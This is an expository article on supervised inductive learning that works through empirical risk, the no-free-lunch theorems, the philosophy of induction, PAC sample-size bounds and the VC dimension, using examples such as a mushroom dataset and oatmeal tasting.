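# Supervised inductive learning and the limits of explaining and verifying what is learned

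## Learning a rule from labelled examples

Supervised inductive learning infers a general rule from examples labelled with the right answer. A programmer who wants a computer to filter spam can try to write down what makes a message spam. Alternatively, people can mark thousands of messages as spam or not spam, and an algorithm can search for a rule that reproduces those labels and, with luck, also classifies new messages correctly. The learning is "supervised" because the examples include answers for checking a candidate rule, and "inductive" because the rule also covers cases nobody has examined yet. Handwriting recognition works this way, as does much of the software that sorts images or predicts which chemical compounds might make useful drugs.

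People often complain that nobody can fully explain what such systems have learned, or verify it before using them. This complaint combines several claims, and separating them requires some vocabulary, which is easiest to introduce with a small example.

### A file of mushrooms

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987) contains 8,124 descriptions of gilled mushrooms. Each description lists 22 features, such as smell, cap colour and habitat, and has a *label* of edible or poisonous. The description is the *input*, usually written x, and the label is y. The features allow about 1.6 quadrillion different descriptions, so the dataset covers at most one possible input in 200 billion.

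A *hypothesis* is a function h that assigns a label to every possible input, including those not in the file. One hypothesis labels a mushroom edible if it smells of almond, of anise or of nothing, and poisonous otherwise. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on extracting logical rules from neural networks, circulated this rule in 1997. According to the notes in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom Database* (1987), it labels 98.52% of the records correctly, and all 120 errors are poisonous mushrooms that it labels edible. Duch's list adds three clauses. Counting a green spore print as a further sign of poison cuts the errors to 48, a condition on the stalks of odourless mushrooms cuts them to 8, and a clause about white caps found among leaves removes the rest. However, the field guide on which the file is based states clearly that no simple rule for edibility exists. Both can be right,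 because fitting all 8,124 records doesn't show that Duch's clauses hold for mushrooms outside the file.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions from which a learning algorithm can choose. Someone has to fix it beforehand, if only by choosing a form for the rules. The *learning algorithm* is a procedure that takes a list of labelled examples and returns one hypothesis from the class. Mitchell (1997), in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand, in which the task is to predict the days on which a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six features describe each day (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast), giving 96 possible days. The class contains 973 rules, which are those that require particular values for some features and ignore the others, plus one that rejects every day.

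Mitchell's algorithm, Find-S, starts from the rule that rejects every day. Whenever the current rule rejects a day that Aldo enjoyed, the algorithm relaxes it just enough to accept that day. After the first day he enjoyed, the rule accepts only that day's exact weather. The second such day has different humidity, so the algorithm drops the humidity condition. After four examples, including one day that Aldo did not enjoy and the algorithm skips, the rule is "sunny, warm, strong wind". Find-S does not show whether other rules in the class fit the same four days equally well.

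### Risk and empirical risk

Scoring a hypothesis requires a *loss function* ℓ, which assigns a number to each mistake. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It can be a poor choice when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose throwing away a good mushroom has a loss of 1 and eating a poisonous one has a loss of 100. The smell rule is 98.5% accurate, but its average loss is 120 × 100 / 8,124, or about 1.48 per mushroom. The rule "throw everything away" is only 48% accurate, but its average loss is 0.52, because 4,208 of the mushrooms in the file are edible.

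Learning theorists represent the source of new mushrooms by a probability *distribution* D over pairs of inputs and labels. D fixes how often each description turns up and how often a mushroom of that description is poisonous. The input need not determine the label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of guessing a person's sex from height: if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, even the best possible rule is wrong for 40% of people of that height.

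The *risk* of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a new draw (X, Y) from D:

R(h) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) ]

With the 0–1 loss this is the probability that h mislabels a new case. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows D. What one can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the n training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ):

Rₙ(h) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ) ]

With the whole file as the training examples, the smell rule's training error is 120/8,124, or 1.48%. The *generalisation gap* is the expected error minus the training error, R(h) − Rₙ(h).

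A small gap between empirical risk and true risk does not by itself make a rule good. A rule that labels every mushroom poisonous is wrong on about half of the file, and if the file is representative, it will be wrong on about half of all new mushrooms too. The gap is close to zero, but the rule is useless. In practice, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf note, the worry is an empirical risk far below the true risk, because people who rely on the empirical risk will then be far too optimistic about the true risk.

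### Independent draws from one distribution

The two risks are related only if the training examples and the new cases come from the same source. The standard assumption is that all of them are drawn independently from the same distribution D (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). This means that D does not change over time and that no draw influences another. Theorists assume nothing else about D, so it may have any shape.

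Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider this assumption safe for handwritten digits from many different people, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where testing is expensive and chemists carefully choose the few compounds they test. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, observes that the assumption is already a kind of "uniformity of nature" principle, the premise that philosophers have long looked for to justify induction. He also reports that specialists disagree about how often the assumption holds.

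The mushroom file fails the test. Its records describe hypothetical specimens of 23 species, which the compilers based on descriptions in the field guide. They also counted species of unknown edibility as poisonous. The 1.48% therefore applies only to the file and does not estimate how often someone who follows the smell rule in a real wood will be poisoned. A difference between the distribution that the examples come from and the one in which a system is used is called *distribution shift*.

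Even where the assumption holds, the empirical risk tends to understate the risk of the hypothesis that an algorithm returns. By the law of large numbers, the empirical risk of a hypothesis fixed in advance approaches its risk as the sample grows, but a learning algorithm selects its hypothesis using the data. For example, a rule made by tossing a coin once for every possible mushroom has one chance in 1,024 of labelling ten given examples correctly. Among a thousand such rules, the chance that at least one does so is about 62%. If one does, an algorithm that minimises empirical risk will return a rule with an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of about one half.

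For this reason practitioners hold data back, dividing the examples at random into three parts. They run the algorithm on the *training set* alone, usually several times with different settings, such as a longer or shorter rule or a larger or smaller network. They then compare the resulting hypotheses on the *validation set* and keep the best. This comparison repeats the problem of the thousand rules on a smaller scale, so the best hypothesis's validation score is again somewhat too good. They use the *test set* only once, at the end. Since it played no part in the selection, the chosen hypothesis is fixed before it is tested, and its average loss on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

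A team can easily start using its test set as a second validation set by looking at the test score, changing the settings and testing again. Held-out data also do not protect against distribution shift, since a random tenth of the mushroom file comes from the same field guide as the other nine tenths.

### The inductive learning hypothesis

Mitchell's *inductive learning hypothesis* is the assumption that a rule that fits a large enough number of examples will also do well on cases outside them. He calls it "the fundamental assumption of inductive learning". He argues that it is needed because the examples are the algorithm's only information about the function to be learned, so without a further assumption, the most anyone can guarantee is a good fit to those examples.

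Taken literally, the assumption is false. A lookup table that stores every training example and answers "edible" to everything else fits the training data perfectly, however many examples there are, but it labels every new poisonous example edible. A restricted version could be true if it specified for which hypothesis classes, from how many examples and with what probability a good fit carries over to new cases. Learning theorists try to prove such versions, the best known of which are PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees. These theorems still rest on assumptions, chiefly that examples are drawn independently and that the hypothesis class is limited in some way, but the assumptions are explicit enough for someone to ask whether they hold in a given case.

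The mathematical work began in the 1960s. E. Mark Gold asked when a learner who receives more and more information about an unknown language will settle on the right one. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, dates the definition to 1964, and Gold's paper followed in 1967. Gold's criterion requires only eventual success, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates with ravens. Somebody who concludes from the first black raven that all ravens are black, and gives this up on meeting a raven of another colour, will end with the right answer about the ravens observed, but may never be certain of having reached it. In the Soviet Union, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis studied learning statistically. Bernoulli's classical theorem states that the frequency of one event approaches its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971),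 in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked when this holds for a whole class of events at once, on a single sample. This question matters when an algorithm selects its hypothesis after seeing the data. They had their results in draft by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, but the proofs did not appear until 1971. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, added a limit on computing time, requiring that learning succeed for every distribution within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

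### What "verified" and "explained" could mean

Verifying a hypothesis in advance means establishing, before anyone uses it, that it satisfies a stated requirement on the inputs it will receive. Some requirements are much harder to verify than others.

One may require only a bound on average error, R(h) ≤ ε, for example that at most 1% of mushrooms are mislabelled. Theorems that deliver such bounds attach a probability to them, and Sterkenburg cautions readers about how to interpret it. The probability applies to the procedure before anyone has drawn the sample, and it means that most samples will lead to a hypothesis whose risk and empirical risk are close. Further argument is needed to conclude that the particular hypothesis learned from one sample, with a low training error, probably has a low risk. Sterkenburg still accepts that such guarantees justify a method, and most practitioners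 proceed as if they did.

Somebody about to eat the mushrooms will care more about rare, serious failures than about average error, and will want assurance that the chance of passing a poisonous mushroom as edible is below one in a million. A 1% bound on average error does not provide this, because every error could be a poisonous mushroom passed as edible, as all 120 errors of the smell rule are. The stricter requirement is still a bound on a probability, but the bound is ten thousand times smaller, and a test set of a few thousand mushrooms provides little evidence about whether a rule meets it.

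Correctness on every input is a different requirement. It means that h(x) must be acceptable for every x in some stated set. This does not depend on a distribution, so an unacceptable output is a failure even if the input is rare. The requirement needs a *specification*, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. A specification is particularly hard to provide for learned systems, because people often resort to learning because they cannot write the rule down. Valiant had this in mind when he remarked that we recognise tables without being able to say what algorithm we use, and he thought machine learning would be especially valuable in such cases.

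These requirements can also be combined. Under Valiant's main definition, the learned rule must never answer yes when the right answer is no, but it may miss a small fraction of the cases where the right answer is yes. A rule for identifying edible mushrooms, for example, must never accept a poisonous one but may reject a small fraction of the edible ones. Valiant proved that algorithms can achieve this, with high probability over the examples, for certain classes of logical formulas, provided that the true rule belongs to the class.

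"Fully explained" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a person has an account of the function from which they could work out the output for any input. Duch's four clauses are such an account. The weights of a neural network also determine every output, but hardly anyone would accept them as an explanation, so the account presumably has to be one that a person can follow. A more modest explanation gives the reason for a single output. For example, a mushroom was labelled "poisonous" because it smelled foul, and would have been whatever the colour of its cap. It may be possible to give such a reason even when nobody has a usable account of the whole function.

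Another question is why training produced this function and not another. The answer lies in the examples, the hypothesis class and the way the algorithm searched, not in the finished rule. Duch wanted the simplest rules he could find, and in this file smell alone separates most of the poisonous mushrooms from the edible ones. With a different file or a preference for different rules, the spore print might have come first. A cook still couldn't learn from any of these explanations why the mushroom is poisonous, because the rule contains no chemistry, only which features go with which labels in 8,124 descriptions.

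## Why examples alone do not determine the rule

Training examples fix the labels of the inputs they contain and leave the labels of all other inputs open. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, show how much this leaves open with a small example. Somebody wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it smells. These allow 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the features fully determine whether a bowl is tasty, exactly one of these rules is correct.

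Now suppose the person has tasted six of the eight kinds, all except the two that are both hot and bright, and disliked every one. Only four rules agree with all six tastings, one for each way of labelling the two remaining kinds. A learning algorithm has to choose among these four. The table shows the share of the untasted kinds that two of these choices get wrong.

| Truth about the two untasted kinds | Error of "neither is tasty" | Error of "only the smelly one is tasty" |
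|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the smelly one is tasty | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only the odourless one is tasty | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 1 | 1/2 |

Both columns average 1/2, and so would the columns for the other two choices, because each choice is completely right under one rule, half right under two and completely wrong under one. The average would be the same for any results from the six tastings. There are 64 possible sets of results and each leaves four rules, so the average error over all 256 rules is also 1/2, whether the predictions come from a careful algorithm or a coin toss.

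Far more rules fit the mushroom file. Each possible description missing from the file doubles the number of rules that fit its records. There are about 1.6 quadrillion possible descriptions, so Duch's four clauses together form one of roughly 2 to the power of 1.6 quadrillion rules that agree with every record.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of count into a general theorem. It depends on measuring error only on inputs that the algorithm has not seen. Ordinary risk also counts new cases that repeat a training input, and on those an algorithm can score well from memory. If all eight kinds of bowl are equally common, someone who remembers the six tastings has a risk of at most 1/4, even if both guesses about the other two kinds are wrong. *Off-training-set error* leaves the repeats out. It is the expected loss on a new case, given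 that its input is not in the training set:

R_off(h) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | X is not a training input ]

The distinction hardly matters when there are many features, because repeats are rare. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the expected difference between the two measures at less than about one in a million for 40 yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples.

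Take any learning algorithm A, and let A(S) be the hypothesis it returns for a sample S of n examples, where n is smaller than the number of possible inputs. Then

E_{D∼U} E_{S∼Dⁿ} [ R_off(A(S)) ] = 1/2

Here D is the distribution the examples come from, and U is a *uniform distribution* over the possible relationships between inputs and labels, which weights them equally. In the oatmeal case, U gives each rule a probability of 1/256. The theorem also allows for partly random labels, where the probability of "tasty" for each kind of bowl is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The formula holds for two labels and the 0–1 loss, but can fail for other loss functions. Schaffer called the result a conservation law because an algorithm's gains on some problems are offset by its losses on others.

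The theorem covers every procedure that turns data into a hypothesis, including absurd ones. Practitioners often choose between learning algorithms by *cross-validation*, in which they repeat the validation-set comparison with different parts of the data held back and keep the algorithm with the lowest error. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the highest error. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that neither method has an advantage on average. He also concluded that a low training error, a large sample and a restricted hypothesis class do not, even together, justify concluding that the off-training-set error is probably low.

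### Hume, Goodman and Mitchell

In 1739–40 David Hume argued that even after seeing two things constantly together, we have "no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond our experience. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the line of thought that leads to Wolpert back to this passage. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconstruct Hume's argument as a dilemma. We cannot show by logic that induction will succeed, because a world in which it fails involves no contradiction. We cannot show it from experience either, since anyone who argues that induction will keep working because it has worked so far is already using induction. The sceptical conclusion depends on both halves of the dilemma, but the no-free-lunch theorem concerns only the first, what logic can show. The theorem adds a count of successes and failures to that half and covers methods Hume did not have in mind, such as always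 expecting the opposite of what has happened before. It does not apply to human reasoning that follows no fixed procedure.

In 1954, Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about what "more of the same" means. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give conflicting predictions for an emerald first examined after that date. The oatmeal case has the same structure: "no bowl is tasty" and "bowls are tasty exactly when they are hot and bright" both fit the six tastings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take Goodman's point to be that even if we were assured that induction works, we would not know which pattern to extend. Goodman went on to ask what makes "green" suitable for predictions and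 "grue" unsuitable. Wolpert and Schaffer did not need to ask this, because they count labellings, and the count is the same however the labellings are described.

Tom Mitchell, who devised the example of Aldo's water sport, applied this point to machine learning in a 1980 report. He defined *bias*, in words that Gordon and desJardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. He considered a learner without bias, which starts with every possible labelling as a hypothesis and only removes those that contradict an example. For any input not among the examples, each remaining hypothesis can be paired with another that gives that input the opposite label and agrees everywhere else. The remaining hypotheses therefore split evenly on each new input, and the learner can only guess, however many examples it has seen.

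Aldo's 96 possible days can be labelled in 2⁹⁶ ways, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Once the labels of four days are known, 2⁹² labellings remain, and for each of the other 92 days, half of these are positive and half negative. Find-S can make predictions for those days because its class contains only 973 rules. Riddle's (1999) lecture notes on a related algorithm likewise attribute that algorithm's ability to generalise to the assumption that the right rule is a list of required feature values. Gordon and desJardins call a restriction on what the class can express a *representational* bias, and one on how the algorithm searches a *procedural* bias. Find-S has both, because its class is restricted and it returns the most restrictive rule that fits the examples.

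Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs a bias to generalise, and it requires no averaging over possible worlds. It leaves open whether some biases are better than others. The no-free-lunch theorem seems to settle that question by showing that every bias does equally badly on average across those worlds.

### Are all algorithms equally good?

Wolpert's own summary, in papers of 1995 and 2002, was that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". The difficulty is that this average gives all 256 oatmeal rules equal weight, which amounts to settling the label of each kind of bowl by a separate coin toss. The six tastings then carry no information about the other two kinds, each of which still has an even chance of being tasty. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate the assumption with a sequence of one million 1s. If all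 sequences are equally likely, the next digit is still as likely to be 0 as 1. Rao, Gordon and Spears objected in 1995 that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible. An algorithm's failure in such a universe is little reason to criticize it.

Wolpert has never denied that some algorithms do better than others in practice. In 1996 he wrote that they do so because real problems are not uniformly distributed. But he argued that users of an algorithm have no formal justification for it until they show that the actual distribution favours it. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) adds that the uniform distribution was never the main message, and that the theorems are a mathematical tool involving no belief about the universe. If one averages over all possible distributions of problems instead of assuming the uniform one, an algorithm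 that beats another under some distributions does correspondingly worse under the rest. Knowing only that the real distribution is non-uniform is therefore no reason to prefer any particular algorithm.

He gives an example in which cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each choose between two simple algorithms. One predicts the more common training label for every new input, and the other predicts the rarer label. The two algorithms always make opposite predictions, so the errors of cross-validation and anti-cross-validation always add up to 1. In a world where all inputs have the same label, anti-cross-validation is wrong every time. But its average error over all worlds is 1/2, so its error must be below 1/2 in some other worlds, and in those worlds cross-validation does worse than random guessing.

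Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over distributions only repeats the problem at a higher level, because it gives equal weight to all distributions, just as the original theorem gave equal weight to all worlds. They also ask what these probabilities could mean. If they are degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that ignorance requires a uniform distribution. If they are physical chances, Wolpert needs to explain what process generates learning problems. The reply seems to succeed against the claim that all algorithms are equally good, because that claim depends on the equal weights. It does not affect Wolpert's more modest claim that nobody can prove, without assumptions, that one algorithm will outperform another.

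One can also prove without any weighting that no learning algorithm is universal. In their 2014 textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if samples cover at most half of the possible inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected risk of at least 1/4 on some distribution where another algorithm has zero risk.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) collects results of this kind for predicting an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The philosopher Hilary Putnam supplied the basic construction in the 1960s. For any prediction program, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program is always wrong about this sequence, but the sequence follows a definite rule, so a different program can predict it perfectly. Putnam added that one can always build a new program that handles both this sequence and every sequence the old program could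 handle. The new program is better than the old one, so in this setting some programs are better than others, but none is best.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods need a second input besides the data, so the sceptical reading is wrong to treat them as functions of the data alone. *Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, chooses the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training examples, and it is undefined until someone supplies a class of hypotheses to choose from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this class a model. It expresses the user's assumption that at least one rule in it has a low enough risk to be useful. One can reasonably ask only that the method do about as well as the model allows.

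If the draws are independent and the class is not too large for the sample, a method that chooses the hypothesis with the fewest training errors has an expected risk that provably approaches the lowest in the class as the sample grows. The same proof with the signs reversed shows that a method that chooses the hypothesis with the most training errors approaches the highest risk in the class. Minimising training error therefore has a justification, relative to the model, that maximising it lacks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald know of no condition under which anyone has proved the reverse for the same class, and think it highly implausible that anyone could.

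This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, which gives both methods the same average error of 1/2. The theorem weights all possible labelings equally, which amounts to choosing every label by coin toss. If there are many possible inputs, almost any rule fixed beforehand is then wrong about half the time. When the class is small enough for the guarantee to be informative, its best and worst rules therefore both have risks close to 1/2, and a method has about the same error whichever of them it approaches.

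Bayesian methods take a different kind of second input, a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the candidates before the data arrive. If the prior expresses a person's actual beliefs, the resulting predictions have the lowest expected error according to those beliefs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect these points with an objection that the philosopher Elliott Sober raised against Hume. Every induction requires some assumption, but it does not follow that all inductions require the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Someone who sorts mushrooms by smell relies on an assumption about mushrooms, which can be a good one even if smell is useless for sorting anything else.

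Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that minimising training error is itself a bias, because it relies on the assumption that the evidence so far is not misleading. They answer that this is already justified if the data are assumed to be independent draws from one distribution. That justification fails if the distribution changes. Neural networks are a harder case for their account. A large network can represent practically any continuous function, so its hypothesis class excludes very little, and the bias lies mostly in which of the many well-fitting functions the training procedure finds. As they acknowledge, the model then cannot be clearly separated from the algorithm, and nobody has written down the assumption that needs defending.

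### Compressible data and simple functions

Goldblum and colleagues propose that real data are simple and that neural networks favour simple functions, an assumption that might serve for many problems. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. No general method can compute this length, but any successful compression gives an upper limit. A sequence of a million 1s has a very short program, but such sequences are rare. At most about one in 500,000 sequences of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself.

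From this they derive a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose that n examples have labels drawn at random from C equally likely classes. A classifier p assigns a probability to each possible label, and its *cross-entropy* CE(p) is the average over the examples of −ln of the probability it gave to the correct label. Spreading the probability evenly yields ln C. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

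CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · [ K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c ]

where K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. A classifier that predicts the labels well makes it possible to store them in fewer bits. Random labels almost never have a shorter description, so the length of the classifier itself must make up for any saving. Once n is large, a classifier of limited size can hardly beat guessing even on the examples it was built to fit.

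Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress real labels to well below the size that random labels would need. This worked for two standard image collections and most of the tabular datasets they tried. The inputs are compressible too. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but after the researchers shuffled the data, the program could reduce it only to 837 megabytes.

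They next tested whether a bias designed for one kind of data would help with another. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small network designed for photographs on the images. Such networks rely on neighbouring pixels being related, but in these images they were not. The networks still predicted well, and an error bound based on how far they could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

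GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, favored simpler number sequences. The probability it gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it, and this effect was stronger in larger versions of the model. But the preference could have come from the vast amount of human text GPT-3 was trained on. To test whether it exists before training, Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from each of several trained and untrained versions of the older GPT-2. They then measured the length of the shortest block that produces each sequence when repeated. The average was 98.36 symbols for random sequences, about 98.0 for untrained networks, and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. The difference between untrained networks and random sequences is statistically beyond doubt, but it is only about a third of a symbol, so nearly all of the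 preference for simplicity in this test came from training.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, compared with 72.0% for the large network alone. On the far bigger ImageNet, it scored 81.1%, compared with 69.8% for the small network alone. On CIFAR-100, it scored about three points lower than the small network. They conclude that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can work for many problems, and that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in decisions about how to build models.

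### What still lacks a justification

The experiments are good evidence against using the theorems to argue that every problem needs its own specially designed algorithm. They do not answer Hume, because they rely on data that people have already collected, and extending the results to the next dataset is another induction. Goldblum and colleagues concede that nobody can prove mathematically what real datasets are like. Simplicity also brings back Goodman's puzzle, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a basic word for "grue", "green" needs the longer definition. The constant c accounts for such differences. It is negligible when there are millions of examples, but with eight kinds of oatmeal it could determine which rule is chosen.

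A justification relative to a model likewise does not support the choice of model or the assumption that all examples come independently from one distribution. A mushroom picker can defend a class of rules about smell and colour by citing what mycologists know, but mycologists learned it from earlier specimens, with assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this regress soon leads beyond machine learning to the general problem of induction. That problem applies to field guides as much as to neural networks. They leave open Wolpert's question of why inference works so well in practice when people know so little beforehand.

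Anyone can still check a finished rule against known answers. If a specification lists the acceptable outputs for each of the eight kinds of bowl, comparing the rule with it requires calculation but no induction. The theorems apply when the right answers for new inputs are unknown.

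## What a finite sample guarantees

No learning method does well in every possible world, but a method that chooses from a limited class of hypotheses can have a guarantee about the risk of the hypothesis it chooses. For a finite class, the proof takes only a few lines, and its only assumption about the source of the examples is that the draws are i.i.d.

### A bound for a finite class

Suppose a class H contains |H| hypotheses, one of which labels every input correctly. The algorithm receives n examples and returns a hypothesis that fits all of them. It may return the wrong one, because other hypotheses can fit the same examples by luck. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the standard calculation of how likely this is, crediting it to Valiant.

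Call a hypothesis bad if its risk is above some tolerance ε. A particular bad hypothesis labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. Since the draws are independent, the probability that it labels all n correctly is below

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

A rule that is wrong 1% of the time, for example, has about one chance in 23,000 of getting 1,000 examples right.

The class may contain many bad hypotheses, and any of them might be lucky. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, which mathematicians call the *union bound*. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so

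P(some bad hypothesis fits all n examples) ≤ |H| · e^(−εn)

To keep this probability at or below a small number δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no bad hypothesis survives and so the hypothesis the algorithm returns has a risk of at most ε.

A *conjunction* is a rule that requires particular answers for some features and ignores the rest, like the rules for Aldo's water sport. With 20 yes-or-no features, each can be required to be "yes", required to be "no", or ignored, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The logarithm of this number is only about 22. With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives (21.97 + 4.61) / 0.01, or about 2,660 examples. These cover at most about a quarter of 1% of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

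This is possible because n grows only logarithmically with the number of rules. Ruling out a single bad rule with the same confidence takes 461 examples, so a class with 3.5 billion times as many rules needs less than six times as many examples. Greater confidence also requires few extra examples. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only 921. Greater accuracy requires many more, because n is inversely proportional to ε. Somebody planning to eat the mushrooms might want an error rate of one in a million, which would take about 27 million examples. As Aaronson notes, no finite number is enough if ε or δ has to be zero.

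The formula also shows how little Aldo's four days establish. His class has 973 rules, and even with ε and δ relaxed to 10%, the formula gives 92 examples, when there are only 96 possible days.

### Why the class has to be restricted

If the class instead contains every possible rule over the 20 features, it has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 rules, because each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs can have either label. The logarithm is then about 727,000, and the formula gives about 73 million examples, or 69 for every possible input.

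A table with 1,048,576 entries would settle the matter, but the learner needs more examples than that because it can't choose which inputs to look up. Suppose that one input accounts for 97.3% of all cases and the others share the remaining 2.7% equally. After 39 million draws, each rare input has turned up once on average, but about 37% have not turned up at all. These unseen inputs make up 1% of all cases, and a hypothesis that fits every example can still be wrong on all of them. For this distribution, the formula overstates the number of examples needed by less than a factor of two.

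With the full class, learning therefore requires seeing nearly every input. The class of conjunctions avoids this because each example rules out conjunctions that would also mislabel many other inputs.

Part of the guarantee holds even if the class doesn't contain the true rule. The proof limits the chance that a bad hypothesis fits the sample, wherever the labels come from. If a conjunction fits all 2,660 examples, the same reasoning applies to it. The class must contain the true rule only to ensure that the algorithm will find a hypothesis that fits.

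### When no rule fits perfectly

Often no hypothesis in the class labels every example correctly. Two people of the same height can differ in sex, and a conjunction may be too simple to capture the pattern in the data. In *agnostic* learning, the learner makes no assumption about the labels and tries only to come close to the lowest risk in the class. A single mistake no longer rules out a hypothesis, so the learner has to compare error rates.

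Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 how unlikely an average of independent draws is to stray far from its expected value. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, applies his inequality to learning. For one hypothesis fixed in advance,

P( |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

The union bound multiplies the right-hand side by |H|. Zhao assumes at this step that the errors of different hypotheses are independent of each other, but the union bound holds without that. This matters because two conjunctions that differ in one condition make many of the same mistakes. Solving for n gives

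n ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(2/δ) ) / (2ε²)

For the conjunctions this is about 136,000 examples, 51 times as many as before. The increase comes from the square, which is there because random fluctuations in an error rate shrink only with the square root of the number of examples. Halving the fluctuations takes four times as much data.

With 136,000 examples, the training error of every conjunction is probably within one percentage point of its risk. The chosen conjunction's risk can still be up to two points higher than the best conjunction's, because training error may be a point too low for the chosen conjunction and a point too high for the best one. Reducing this maximum gap to one point takes about 545,000 examples.

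The table gives the results of both formulas for ε = δ = 0.01.

| Class | Examples if a rule fits perfectly | Examples if none need fit |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 461 | 26,492 |
| Conjunctions with at most two conditions (801 rules) | 1,130 | 59,921 |
| All conjunctions (3.5 billion rules) | 2,658 | 136,353 |
| All rules over 20 features | 73 million | 3.6 billion |

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

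Both formulas fail when the class is infinite, yet some infinite classes are easy to learn. One example is the class of rules that label a mushroom poisonous if its cap is wider than t centimetres. There is one rule for every number t, but the rules can label two caps of 5 and 8 centimetres in only three ways: both poisonous, only the wider one poisonous, or neither. The rules for t = 6 and t = 7, for instance, give these two caps the same labels. On n caps of different widths, the class produces only n + 1 labellings.

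Vapnik and Chervonenkis built their theory on counts of this kind. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a hypothesis for every way of labelling them. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. The cap-width rules have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single cap, because t can lie above or below its width, but they don't shatter any pair, because no rule labels the narrower cap poisonous and the wider one edible.

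Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. Suppose each mushroom is a point on a chart of cap width against stem height, and each rule classifies every point on one side of a line as poisonous. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate any corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. This gives all eight labellings.

No set of four points allows all sixteen labellings. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross. And if three of the points lie on one line, no line can separate the middle one from the other two.

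A class needs at least 2ᵏ hypotheses to shatter k inputs, so a finite class has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|. For conjunctions over 20 features, this gives a limit of 31, but the actual VC dimension is 20. They shatter the 20 inputs that have exactly one "no" each, because a rule can reject any subset of these inputs and accept the rest by requiring "yes" for the features where the rejected ones have "no". The class of all rules shatters the entire set of 1,048,576 inputs.

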